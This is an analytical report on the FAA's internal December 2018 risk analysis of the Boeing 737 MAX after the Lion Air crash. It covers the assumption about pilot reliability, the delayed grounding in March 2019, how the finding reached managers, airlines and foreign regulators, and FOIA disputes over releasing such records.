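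Aircraft designers normally rely on pilots to handle some failures, and they did so before MCAS. Pilots routinely deal with failed engines and faulty instruments, and it would be very hard to build an aircraft that was safe without any action by its crew. But if pilots are the backup for a sensor, the FAA needs to know how often they fail, as it would for any other backup. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds, but the Boeing test pilot in the 2012 simulator session took more than ten.

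In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, reported that the agency was still short of quantifiable data on human performance and that its guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old (AVweb, *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*). Measuring how crews react is also harder if the manufacturer is involved. When the FAA tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure in a simulator before letting the MAX return to service, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the tests, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

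FAA officials also defended the plan as a whole, under which the directive would protect passengers until Boeing removed the underlying fault. Bahrami told the committee that the agency had used its risk method "the right way", although he did not know the details of the analysis. The calculation did support the plan in that the interim figure on the form was below the guideline. But the FAA had issued the directive 26 days before its staff finished the calculation. The assumption that 99 crews in 100 would succeed was also largely an assumption that the directive would work, so the calculation could not be evidence for that.

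The House committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing had been "gambling" with the public's safety, but that word could describe any decision to accept a risk temporarily, and the FAA makes many such decisions. A fairer criticism is that the board saw only one estimate of the risk, when the true risk might have been ten or 30 times higher.

### 10 to 13 March 2019

On Monday 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA notified other countries' regulators that the MAX remained airworthy. It acknowledged outside reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash, but said it had not received data from which to draw conclusions or take action.

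By Tuesday 12 March, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the aircraft. Airlines in several more countries, including Brazil, India and South Korea, had stopped flying it. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. He added that no other authority had given the FAA data that would justify one.

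According to The Independent, the inspector general found that individual FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said the estimate suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never completed the estimate, and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data.

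For a fleet of 387 aircraft, a 25 percent chance of a crash in 60 days works out to one crash per 220 aircraft-years, about 42 times the rate the FAA had calculated in December. If false activations were as common as the December analysis implied, that rate would also mean that roughly four crews in ten failed to handle them. The estimate was crude, but two crashes in the fleet's short history suggest an even higher rate.

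Wallace reported for CNN, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, that the inspector general also described competing data suggesting that the two crashes did not involve the same system. That title implies that headquarters rejected the engineers' advice. According to AVweb, the FAA did not overrule anyone but delayed its decision so that it could obtain and interpret better data. The two accounts differ more about motive than about events. In both, officials heard a recommendation to ground the aircraft and left it flying while they waited.

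On the morning of Wednesday 13 March, Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. The company showed FAA officials the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft and explained the similarities. It had also found an actuator that moves the Ethiopian aircraft's wing flaps in the retracted position. This mattered because MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Investigators had not yet read the aircraft's flight recorders. Bahrami recalled going straight to Elwell's office and saying, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m., citing the evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data. Canada grounded the aircraft the same day.

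HSToday reported that the inspector general concluded overall that the FAA had followed its own process for assessing risk after the accidents. That clears officials of breaking the rules, but the process may have required too much evidence. The FAA wanted data showing that the MAX was unsafe before grounding it, while other regulators wanted data showing that it was safe before letting it fly. Either approach might be reasonable after one unexplained crash of a new aircraft. But by March the FAA was dealing with a second crash, and its own board had found a dangerous fault in the MAX three months earlier.

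At the engineer's estimated rate, a three-day delay with the whole fleet flying would have meant about 2.7 expected deaths, nearly as many as the guideline allowed for the interim period. The actual risk was lower because other countries had already grounded many of the aircraft.

### How much of the criticism depends on hindsight

Michael Stumo's daughter died on the Ethiopian flight. In *Statement of Michael Stumo* (2020), he accepted that people could argue about whether the FAA and Boeing should have known of the danger before the Lion Air crash, but wrote that "there is no excuse" after it.

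Nobody appears to have published a formal decision analysis of the FAA's choice in December 2018. The closest is the National Academies' review of TARAM, which recommended a general method for making such decisions under uncertainty but did not apply it to the MAX. The FAA's own figures are enough for a rough judgment.

The second crash does not by itself prove that the board was wrong to let the MAX fly. On the FAA's assumptions, the fleet had a 97 percent chance of reaching July without a crash, so a crash could have followed even a good decision. If one crew in ten would have failed, the fleet still had about a 77 percent chance of reaching July without a crash. Had it done so, few people would have heard of the analysis, although the decision would have been just as risky. The claim that the FAA should obviously have grounded the MAX in December therefore relies heavily on hindsight,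 especially since Boeing had apparently not told the agency about its test pilot's slow response.

Even without hindsight, the board can be criticized for relying too heavily on one assumption. Suppose the engineers were almost certain that one crew in 100 would fail, but allowed a 1 percent chance that half of all crews would. The average failure rate would rise from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, enough to raise the form's 2.01 expected deaths to the guideline of three. With a 5 percent chance, the figure would be about seven deaths. The FAA tells its engineers not to assume the worst, but this calculation only averages over the possibilities. After one crash in two known activations, it would have been hard to justify a chance of less than 1 percent that half of all crews would fail.

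A risk above the guideline would have given the board a reason to ask for more protection than the directive offered, such as simulator training, a halt to deliveries or an earlier software deadline, but it would not have obliged the FAA to ground the fleet. The board could also have reviewed its decision as the fleet grew and the software fix remained undelivered. The later draft handbook has a stricter limit for preventing a second catastrophic accident, which comes to one expected death. The MAX would have exceeded that limit even using the figure on the form.

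The delay in March is harder to excuse. Suppose someone in December gave a 5 percent chance that half of all crews would fail to respond correctly, and otherwise trusted the FAA's estimate. After one more activation ended in a crash, that person should have raised the 5 percent to about 72 percent. Officials did not know until 13 March that MCAS had probably activated on the Ethiopian flight, and the competing data gave them some reason for doubt. But they knew that the fault was still in the aircraft, that the fleet's safety depended on crews responding correctly, and that no one had measured how often they would.

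## Passing the finding on: managers, pilots and foreign regulators

The Corrective Action Review Board in Seattle chose how to deal with the fault in the 737 MAX, but others could have tested its assumption about pilots or prepared in case it was wrong. Senior FAA managers could have ordered simulator trials, airlines could have trained their crews, and foreign regulators could have set stricter rules. They had to know what the engineers had calculated to see the need for these steps.

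Managers, pilots and foreign regulators had most to learn from the rate the analysis implied, which was one false activation per 94 aircraft-years. At that rate, two or three crews would probably face a false activation in the seven months before the new software was due. American Airlines had 24 MAXs when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An airline with that many had about a one-in-seven chance that one of its crews would face a false activation before July. It is unclear whether anyone at the FAA put the finding in those terms.

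| Who | What they had before the second crash | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective Action Review Board | The analysis and the proposed remedy | How hard its members questioned the assumption about pilots |
| Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official | Briefings on the crash and the directive | Whether he knew of the estimate of 15 crashes |
| Dan Elwell, acting head of the FAA | Discussions of the directive | Whether he knew that the analysis existed |
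| DeFazio and Larsen in Congress | A briefing that described the crash as a "one-off" | Whether the officials who briefed them knew of the analysis |
| Airlines and pilots | The directive and Boeing's description of MCAS | Whether any airline heard of the analysis |
| Transport Canada | The directive and some findings from the FAA | Whether those findings included the main figures |
| Regulators in Europe, Indonesia and Ethiopia | Probably notice of the directive | Whether the FAA told them about the analysis |

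### Senior managers

Bahrami ran an organization of about 7,000 people and reported directly to the head of the FAA. He was the highest-ranking FAA official House Democrats formally interviewed, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020), so they never formally interviewed Elwell. The transcript, *Interview of Ali Bahrami* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2019), is therefore the best evidence of what the agency's leaders knew. Bahrami was not under oath, but committee staff reminded him that lying to Congress is a crime. Three government lawyers sat with him.

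Bahrami described how the FAA normally handles a fault in aircraft already in service. Engineers in Seattle evaluate the problem, the review board agrees on a correction, and the Seattle office drafts and signs the directive. Senior officials are then briefed, and "often we simply concur", he said. Bahrami discussed the November directive with Elwell and others before the FAA issued it, but he suggested no changes. He said he was not technically competent enough to direct the specialists, who worked about four levels below him.

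In a system like this, senior managers can learn of a decision without learning the reasoning behind it. A manager could have been told, accurately, that pilots had a procedure to follow and that Boeing was rewriting the software. But the manager might never have learned that the plan relied on 99 crews in 100 responding correctly, or how many crashes the engineers expected if the software stayed as it was.

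Bahrami also said that when a manufacturer and the FAA's specialists disagree during certification, they take the dispute up one level at a time. He gave the example of Gulfstream, a business jet maker. A specialist wanted a change to an emergency exit that would have spoiled the design, and Gulfstream took the matter all the way to the official who then held Bahrami's job. Nobody had a similar reason to push the MAX analysis upward, because Boeing and the FAA agreed that the software had to change. The comparison is loose because the procedure for aircraft in service is different, but an agency that mostly sends disputes to its leaders may fail to send them a serious finding that everyone accepts.

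When committee staff asked Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, about the December analysis, he replied, "I'm not familiar with the details of it." The House committee later described him as "unaware" of the analysis, which goes further than his words. He may have known that it existed, or heard its conclusion without the numbers. But he had apparently not studied its main estimate of the danger, even though he was speaking a year after the engineers finished the analysis, nine months after the second crash and one day after FAA officials had briefed the committee's staff on it.

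Some of Bahrami's other answers also suggest that he knew little about it. He did not recall the FAA asking Boeing for a training proposal in December 2018, although the agency had done so in writing. He told House committee staff that the FAA had grounded the fleet with a special order instead of an airworthiness directive because a directive requires evidence of an unsafe condition. After the Ethiopian crash, he said, the agency "still really didn't have any evidence" of one, because it had thought that its interim action had reduced the risk. Yet the estimate of 15 crashes already took the interim action into account, and the Seattle board was planning a second directive. Bahrami may have meant only that nobody yet knew why the Ethiopian aircraft had crashed, but even then his answer would be strange from someone who had the December figures in mind.

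Some evidence suggests that MAX business also reached Bahrami directly. On 24 January 2019 Beth Pasztor, Boeing's vice president for safety in its airliner division, emailed to ask for a few minutes of his time about Lion Air, and they scheduled a call for the next day. The House committee could not establish whether they spoke. Bahrami did not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes, but the FAA wrote that he communicated with the company regularly on safety. Five days after the planned call, Pasztor's deputy sent the FAA Boeing's proposal that pilots needed only written training on MCAS. If the call took place, Bahrami was closer to the problem than he remembered, though this would not prove that he knew of the analysis.

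DeFazio asked the FAA in writing who had known of the analysis when the engineers made it. The agency replied, truthfully, that committee staff had interviewed the people who prepared it, but it did not say who else had known. The FAA also withheld its internal messages on the subject, so nobody outside the agency can tell how far up its hierarchy the finding was passed. This refusal is not evidence of a cover-up. An agency can have legitimate reasons to protect internal discussions, and the FAA had by then given the committee more than 35,000 pages and made six other employees available for interviews.

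If Bahrami had known the figures in December, he could have asked someone independent to check the assumption about pilots, ordered simulator trials, or pressed Boeing for an earlier software date. He described himself as the FAA's chief safety officer, and he had authority over several offices that were working on different parts of the problem. When he recommended grounding the fleet in March, the agency did so the same day.

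### The unfinished review and the training board

In January 2019, the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, which supervises the Boeing employees who do certification work for the agency, began reviewing how Boeing had designed MCAS and how the FAA had approved it. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this was the FAA's first detailed analysis of the system. It also gave the agency its first full picture of how MCAS worked, almost two years after it had certified the aircraft.

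The office's draft of 8 February found no violation. It listed some assumptions, made by Boeing and accepted by the FAA, as matters for improvement, but none of them required corrective action. The committee did not specify the assumptions. After the Ethiopian crash, the FAA considered the draft "overtaken by events" and abandoned it, but the file's metadata show that an FAA employee opened and printed it on 11 March, the day after the crash.

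A finished version of the draft might have reassured managers more than it alarmed them. The office was checking whether Boeing had complied with the rules, and an aircraft can comply and still be unsafe. The review would have been more useful if the staff writing it had also had the risk analysis. They would have known that the safety of the fleet depended on nearly every crew responding correctly, and could have asked Boeing what evidence it had that crews would do so.

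The FAA's reviewers may have come close to finding such evidence. According to the draft, they could not trace all of Boeing's supporting material through the official certification documents. Some of it was in emails and internal "coordination sheets", which Boeing was able to provide. Boeing had recorded its test pilot's slow response to MCAS in at least six coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018. The company apparently never shared that result with the FAA, so the reviewers probably saw other sheets or other versions. But the FAA was asking for the kind of document that contained the result, at a time when the result could still have changed its plans.

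The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements could have tested the assumption more directly. They were negotiating with Boeing that winter over training for the new software. Bahrami told House committee staff that engineers, not training officials, normally review a manufacturer's hazard assessments, because training officials would not understand them. He agreed that training officials should still learn what could happen if a system failed. It is unknown whether anyone showed them the December analysis. If the FAA treated it like a hazard assessment, the training officials did not know how much depended on pilots' responses, though they were best placed to measure them.

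A simulator trial that put 30 ordinary airline crews through an unexpected false activation might have been enough to show the FAA that its figure of one failure in 100 was badly wrong. If one crew in ten would fail, the chance that all 30 would succeed is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so the trial would almost certainly have exposed a failure rate that high. Confirming the FAA's figure would have required a larger trial, with about 300 crews and no failures.

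The original training simulators would have made the trial difficult. David Turnbull, who directs aircraft certification at Transport Canada, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they could not properly reproduce the procedure for a runaway stabilizer (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #7 for Transport, Infrastructure and Communities*). Canadian officials discovered the problem, and it has since been fixed, but in December 2018 the FAA would have had to get the simulators reprogrammed or use Boeing's own. Crews may also do better in a simulator, where they expect an emergency, than on a routine flight. Discovering that pilots could not practice the procedure would have given the FAA reason to doubt that 99 percent of them would carry it out.

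These offices had communicated poorly before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that Bahrami set up after the crashes, found that during certification, information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments and gone to disconnected groups. Bahrami agreed and said that communication within the agency "definitely needs improvement".

By February 2019, different groups within the FAA again each held part of the relevant information. The Seattle engineers had the risk estimate, the oversight office had its draft review, the training officials had Boeing's claim that MCAS did not affect pilots' skills, and the accident investigators had the data from the Lion Air flight. The House committee did not identify anyone who had put all of this together before the second crash.

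### The briefing to Congress

Six days after the date on the draft review, Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed DeFazio and Larsen on the Lion Air crash. At the December 2019 hearing, DeFazio recalled that the officials had called it a "one-off". The House committee cites only his remarks for this, not a recording or minutes. Bahrami's testimony is compatible with DeFazio's account but more cautious. He said the first accident "could have been an isolated case" and that the FAA did not know whether it was.

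Whether it was misleading to call the crash a one-off depends on what the officials had seen. An official who had read the whole analysis would have been leaving out its main finding, but one who knew only that the Seattle board considered the interim risk acceptable might honestly have described the crash that way.

DeFazio and Larsen could not ground an aircraft, but they could have asked to see the analysis, called FAA and Boeing officials to a public hearing, or pressed the agency to require simulator training. They had only 24 days before the next crash, and congressional inquiries usually take longer than that to change anything. Still, a senior official might have had to read the analysis to answer their questions.

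### What the FAA told pilots

In its November directive, the FAA explicitly warned that a false reading from a single sensor could lead to repeated nose-down commands and possibly cause the aircraft to hit the ground. Airlines had to add nine signs of the problem to their flight manuals, such as a shaking control column or airspeed readings that disagreed. The text closely followed a bulletin that Boeing had sent to airlines the day before, and neither document mentioned MCAS.

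Besides citing the risk of confusing pilots, the FAA said it left out the name MCAS because the system's role in the accident was still unclear. The House committee quotes this explanation, which the agency gave DeFazio in writing.

That claim is hard to reconcile with Bahrami's testimony. He told House committee staff that FAA staff had shown him the point in the flight recorder data where MCAS activated. He recalled that this was about two or three days after the crash, before the directive. Investigators still had much to learn about the accident, but the FAA already knew that MCAS was involved.

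The concern about confusing pilots is stronger, and Bahrami independently defended it. But the name MCAS was unfamiliar only because Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let it remove the system from pilots' manuals, and the agency had agreed. That omission then became the justification for leaving MCAS out of the directive. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS to airlines because they had pressed it for more information, and newspapers were soon reporting on the system.

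It remains unclear who made the decision. The New York Times reported that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to remove the only mention of MCAS. Bahrami assumed this was someone in Seattle and did not know whether Boeing had asked for the change.

Mica Endsley, the human-factors expert who testified at the hearing, objected to more than the missing name. In written answers that the House committee quotes, she called the directive "clearly insufficient" to prevent the second accident. She wrote that the list of signs was long and did not point clearly to this failure. The signs also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which would slow the crew's diagnosis. Most importantly, in her view, the FAA had not required any training.

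The way MCAS worked supports her point about diagnosis. It paused whenever a pilot used the thumb switch, so a crew could easily believe they had solved the problem. One of the nine signs, a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, worked on fewer than 20 percent of MAXs because of a separate software error. Crews would also have been startled. In its analysis, the FAA assumed that nearly all pilots would react successfully within ten seconds, but a University of North Dakota researcher had concluded in 2016 that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

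The Ethiopian flight suggests that the lack of training mattered more than the omission of the name MCAS. The crew recognized that they needed to disconnect the electric trim, and knowing the name would not have helped them move the stabilizer by hand at high speed. Practice might have taught them to control their speed first, if the simulator could reproduce the problem.

By the time the engineers finished their analysis in December, pilots could have learned that MCAS existed, what triggered it and which procedure to use. They did not know the FAA's estimate of how likely they were to need the procedure, or how reliably they had to perform it for the agency's plan to work. There is no sign that the FAA shared either figure with any airline or pilots' union.

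Pil
ots' unions could have used the FAA's analysis. On 27 November, six days before it was dated, Boeing officials met representatives of the Allied Pilots Association, which represents 15,000 American Airlines pilots. The pilots were angry that the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS. If they had also known that the FAA was counting on 99 crews in 100 to respond correctly, they could have asked where that number came from and demanded simulator sessions. Airlines could have trained their crews without waiting for an order, postponed deliveries of new aircraft, or bought the optional display that made the sensor warning work, though Bahrami pointed out that pilots do not need this warning to fly the aircraft and have other cues.

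The FAA would have had to word such a notice carefully. A headline figure of 15 crashes could have led pilots and passengers to expect one within weeks, although the agency estimated that the risk on any single flight was very small. The FAA did not give this as its reason for keeping the analysis internal, but it is a reasonable concern. The agency could have addressed this concern without publishing the whole document, by telling airlines that two or three crews might face the fault before July and that the decision to keep flying assumed almost none of them would fail.

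### Canada and other regulators

When the FAA issues an emergency directive, it notifies regulators in other countries. They can adopt the directive, add their own requirements or ban the aircraft from their airspace. They usually rely heavily on the country where the aircraft was designed. Turnbull told the Canadian committee that a regulator checking another country's certification can judge only from the information it receives.

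The clearest evidence about what a foreign regulator knew comes from Nicholas Robinson, Transport Canada's director general of civil aviation. He said at the same hearing that his department had known the FAA's analysis existed but did not receive it until after the Ethiopian crash, when it asked for a copy. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Canada asks for the findings but does not routinely request the detailed calculations. Robinson said it had requested and reviewed the findings after the Lion Air crash.

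The FAA had apparently told Canada that the analysis existed, and it handed over the document when Canada asked, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment. But when a committee member asked when Canada first learned of the analysis, Robinson gave no date. He also didn't specify what the findings contained. They may have included the estimate of 15 crashes, or little more than a conclusion that the MAX could keep flying until Boeing changed the software.

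A written question in the Canadian House of Commons on 25 January 2021, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2021), covered many of these gaps. It asked whether the FAA had given Canada the findings of any risk analysis, including the likelihood of fatal crashes, and whether officials had told the transport minister about them. It also asked whether Canada had considered grounding the MAX or doing its own risk analysis between the two crashes. Robinson's testimony does not settle these points, so the natural place to look for answers is the government's written reply.

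Canada might have made good use of the full analysis. It had already gone further than other countries by requiring extra crew training. During the later review of the redesigned aircraft, its specialists discovered the problem with the simulators and were, by Robinson's account, the first to call for simulator training. They also added a step that lets pilots silence a false stall warning, which they considered a serious distraction. This work took the same skills as questioning an assumption about how reliably crews will respond. But Canada spent about 15,000 hours on the modifications after two crashes had shown how serious the danger was, and its staff might not have examined one FAA calculation as closely in December 2018.

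It is unclear whether the FAA told regulators in Europe, Indonesia or Ethiopia about the analysis. European officials had the expertise to check the calculation. Indonesia was investigating the Lion Air crash and the flight the day before, which were then the only known cases of crews facing a false activation. Its investigators could have told the FAA how far those crews' performance fell short of the assumed success rate. Ethiopia could have required extra training for its MAX pilots or stopped them from flying the aircraft.

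In March 2019 the FAA expected foreign regulators to give it information. Bahrami told House committee staff that when foreign officials called to say they were grounding the MAX, he asked what data they had, and none gave him any. Elwell made the same point in public. At least one foreign regulator, Transport Canada, had still not received the FAA's own analysis when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

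## Bringing the finding into public view: Congress, the press and records law

The public first learned of the FAA's internal December 2018 analysis on 31 July 2019, more than four months after the second crash, when The Wall Street Journal published *Regulators Found High Risk of Emergency After First Boeing MAX Crash* (2019). The article reported that the analysis had found a high likelihood of a similar cockpit emergency within months. The reporters relied on an FAA official and other people who knew of the analysis. One of them said it "didn't take that much" for the malfunction to occur.

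That was a fair account of the engineers' figures. At one false activation per 94 aircraft-years, a fleet of 350 aircraft had roughly a 60 percent chance of at least one within three months. But the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would recover, which meant 100 emergencies for every crash. Press coverage soon lost the distinction between an emergency and a crash. A day later, in China Daily's *Regulators found high risk for 2nd Boeing 737 MAX crash*, Reeves (2019) wrote that regulators had realized a second fatal crash was likely. The Daily Beast's *Internal FAA Analysis Found ‘High Risk of Emergency’ After First 737 Max* ran under the words "They knew".

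In October, Pasztor and Tangel (2019) reported in *‘Why Is This Airplane Still Flying?’* that the FAA's models projected a high likelihood of a similar emergency within about a year, even in the most optimistic scenario. This suggests that the engineers tried more than one set of assumptions, although the form sent to the review board appears to give a single value for each risk.

### The release in Congress

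The House committee had been asking the FAA for records since 1 April 2019. The analysis is numbered 28,834 to 28,842 in the series of pages the FAA gave DeFazio, so the agency had probably handed over more than 28,000 other pages first. A large batch of emails the committee had requested in April arrived only two days before the December hearing, and DeFazio said others were still missing.

DeFazio began the hearing on 11 December by releasing the analysis, dated 373 days earlier, along with other documents. He asked for the committee's consent under export-control law only as a precaution, because the House's lawyers had advised that the Constitution already allowed the release. Republican staff had been able to see the documents beforehand, and no member objected.

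The Journal reported the same day that the MAX could have averaged one crash every two to three years, according to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* (2019). That rate matches 15 crashes over 30 to 45 years, but it is an average for a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft. For the 300 or so in service in December 2018, the same estimate implies one crash in about 31 years.

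An FAA spokesperson told the Journal that "it was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed". The agency also said that such analyses tend to overstate risk, partly because they take the most conservative approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. That conflicts with the FAA's later draft handbook, which tells engineers to give their best estimate and not to inflate it. The defense is especially weak for the MAX analysis because its assumption about pilots was probably far too optimistic.

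Boeing had known about the analysis all along. The FAA told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in written answers that the review board had considered it on 28 November 2018, 12 December (11 December in some accounts) and 6 February 2019. A Boeing safety engineer attended each meeting as an observer. The first meeting took place five days before the date on the analysis, so the engineers presumably had an earlier version. That may be why the Journal dated the analysis to November.

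On 13 February 2019, the manager of the FAA's Seattle certification office and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX met to sign a correction schedule based on the analysis. The "one-off" briefing to DeFazio and Larsen took place the next day. Bahrami may not have known of the analysis, but by then the FAA had been discussing it with Boeing for more than two months.

### The rules on confidentiality

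The FAA does not appear to have a published policy on releasing TARAM results. It publishes its airworthiness directives, which describe a danger and order a correction, but the November directive contained no estimate of risk. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* noted that the handbook was the only published guidance on the method. An outsider could therefore learn the method without learning the result for a particular aircraft.

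The FAA told FlightGlobal that its board had used different TARAM results for the MAX to support the November directive, and that another analysis, completed on 12 March 2019, supported the grounding the next day. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Elwell's statement on 12 March that there was no basis for a grounding. It is also unclear whether the FAA meant the Seattle engineer's unfinished estimate or a separate analysis. If the agency published these documents, outsiders could check these points.

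The December form carries its export-control and proprietary markings in a banner, "CONTROLLED//SP-EXPT/SP-PROPIN", of a kind that US agencies use for sensitive but unclassified information. If FAA staff had added the banner in December 2018, it might help explain why they did not circulate the analysis.

They more likely added it when they prepared the papers for Congress. The same banner appears on slides that Boeing made for its own safety board in November 2018. In both documents it is next to the page numbers for DeFazio's committee, and Boeing had little reason to put a government marking on its internal slides. The markings therefore probably complicated the release in 2019 but had no effect in 2018, though this evidence isn't proof. There was also little reason to put the main figure under export control, since knowing how many crashes to expect would not help anyone build an aircraft.

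Anyone can ask for a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Two of these exemptions might have covered the FAA's analysis.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, including documents that staff write to help their agency reach a decision, so that they can give frank advice without worrying about how it will look in public. The FAA's engineers prepared the analysis to help the board choose a remedy, which makes it nearly a typical example of such a document. A requester could have argued that, since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects in order to withhold a document. The argument that agencies must usually release facts would have been weaker, because an estimate that depends on a guess about pilots is closer to an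 opinion.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a company or another outside party. In December 2018, an agency that had required a company to submit such information generally had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm before it could withhold it. The Supreme Court dropped that test in June 2019, making it easier to withhold company information.

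These exemptions allow an agency to refuse a request, but they do not forbid it to publish its own conclusions. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose company secrets without legal authority. The FAA could have obeyed that law by leaving out any confidential data from Boeing, and still published its estimate of crashes and its assumption about pilots.

FOIA was also of little use to people who did not know the analysis existed. Apart from Boeing, Transport Canada is the only outside body known to have heard of it before the second crash, and it did not get a copy until afterwards. Agencies have 20 working days to answer a FOIA request and often take much longer.

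### The Flyers Rights lawsuit

A dispute over other MAX documents shows how long a contested request can take. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, and its president, Paul Hudson, sued the FAA in 2019 for the documents the agency was using to decide whether the aircraft could return to service. The agency found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4.

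A federal district court ruled for the FAA in September 2021. It rejected the argument that the documents' importance to the public was relevant under Exemption 4, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021). An appeals court upheld the ruling in June 2023. Tatel (2023), writing for all three judges in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, rejected four arguments.

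| What Flyers Rights argued | How the court answered |
|---|---|
| Boeing could not expect confidentiality, because it and the FAA had promised openness | General promises of transparency did not tell Boeing that the FAA would release these documents |
| The FAA had written some of the comments itself, so it had not obtained them from Boeing | The exemption still applies if the agency's comments would reveal Boeing's confidential information |
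| Boeing's methods of showing that it met the rules had become part of the FAA's "secret law" | The methods were specific to the MAX and bound nobody else, so they were not law |
| The FAA could have removed the confidential parts and released the rest | The FAA had shown that only meaningless fragments would remain |

Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen" on the subject, but the court did not consider this a commitment to release particular documents. The court also cited an FAA order that forbids staff to release manufacturers' proprietary data without written permission. Boeing argued that disclosure would reveal its design details and testing methods to competitors.

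The ruling on the FAA's own comments matters most for the December analysis, which the agency also wrote. Under Tatel's opinion, agencies can sometimes disclose their analysis without revealing the confidential information behind it, and they must explain why when they cannot. They therefore have no blanket right to withhold whatever they write about a company. The FAA had released two sets of comments in redacted form. If someone had requested the December analysis, the agency might have argued that the forecast of 4,800 aircraft came from Boeing, but it would have had a much harder time arguing that the estimate of 15 crashes revealed a commercial secret. Exemption 5 would have given the FAA a stronger basis for withholding the analysis, but the Flyers Rights case did not test that exemption.

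In *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023), Hudson complained that independent experts still could not reach their own conclusions about the MAX. Six aviation safety experts supported Flyers Rights in court. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, uses the case as an example of how companies' submissions can inform the public about safety risks and whether agencies are doing their jobs. The criticism has merit, because Exemption 4 depends on whether information is commercial and confidential, and the courts did not weigh Boeing's interest against the public's. Even if Flyers Rights had won, it would have waited more than three years for the documents.

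### What the FAA did not tell Congress

Congress is in a stronger position than a FOIA requester because FOIA's exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold information from Congress. But the FAA left important questions unanswered.

At the hearing, DeFazio asked Dickson to look into who had received the analysis, and Dickson replied, "Of course." When DeFazio followed up in writing, the agency did not list the recipients, although it listed 32 interviews with Boeing workers by job title and date in the same set of answers.

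DeFazio also asked for the dates, subjects and copies of Bahrami's communications with Boeing between the two crashes. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked whether Bahrami had the TARAM information in December 2018 and, if not, who did. Both times the FAA referred to Bahrami's interview with committee staff, which had not settled either question.

The FAA did not openly refuse any of these requests or give a legal reason for leaving them unanswered, so the committee had no stated objection to challenge.

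### Would publication have prevented the second crash?

Suppose the FAA had published a one-page summary of its analysis on 3 December 2018, giving the estimate of 15 crashes without new software, the date the software was expected, and the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail. To prevent the Ethiopian crash, someone would then have had to ground the aircraft, or prepare its crew much better, within 97 days.

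The November directive and the newspaper coverage of MCAS that followed had already made much of the danger public. Yet no country is known to have grounded the MAX before the second crash, only Canada required extra crew training, and airlines accepted nearly 150 more of the planes. Boeing said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." Stumo recalled that Sangeeta Suneja, the mother of the Lion Air pilot, called for simulator training, but that "few paid attention to her" and many people blamed the pilots.

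This is the best evidence that publication would have changed little, but it is not conclusive. Slashdot's *Internal FAA Review Saw High Risk of 737 MAX Crashes* (2019) quotes the Journal as writing that the analysis showed a substantially greater risk than Boeing or the FAA had indicated publicly. People who dismissed a grieving mother's warning might have taken an official estimate more seriously. They would also have learned from the summary how much the FAA was relying on pilots.

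The figures alone would not have taught a crew how to control the aircraft. John Cox, an airline captain and safety consultant, testified about informal simulator tests in which European and North American pilots let the aircraft reach very high speeds, as the Ethiopian crew had. Cox agreed with DeFazio that the pilots in the tests had known the failure was coming. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told the committee that pilots needed simulator practice and that reading about the problem on an iPad was "not even close to sufficient". Publication could have helped mainly by leading pilots' unions to demand such practice.

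Ethiopian Airlines could have grounded its MAXs or trained their crews more thoroughly. But the simulators of the time did not properly reproduce the procedure, and correcting them might have taken longer than 97 days. The FAA would probably have told any airline that asked for advice that the risk was low enough to keep flying the aircraft, because the board had concluded this.

**Foreign regulators** had the best chance of preventing the Ethiopian crash, since they could stop flights immediately. Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported in The Seattle Times that these regulators had already received Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS, which concluded that the system met the rules. The FAA's estimate would have given them a reason to look again. In March 2019, at least ten authorities grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA, but they were responding to a second crash, which had happened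 less than two days earlier. The Ethiopian flight was going from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, so a European ban would not have stopped it unless Ethiopia, Kenya or the airline had also grounded the plane.

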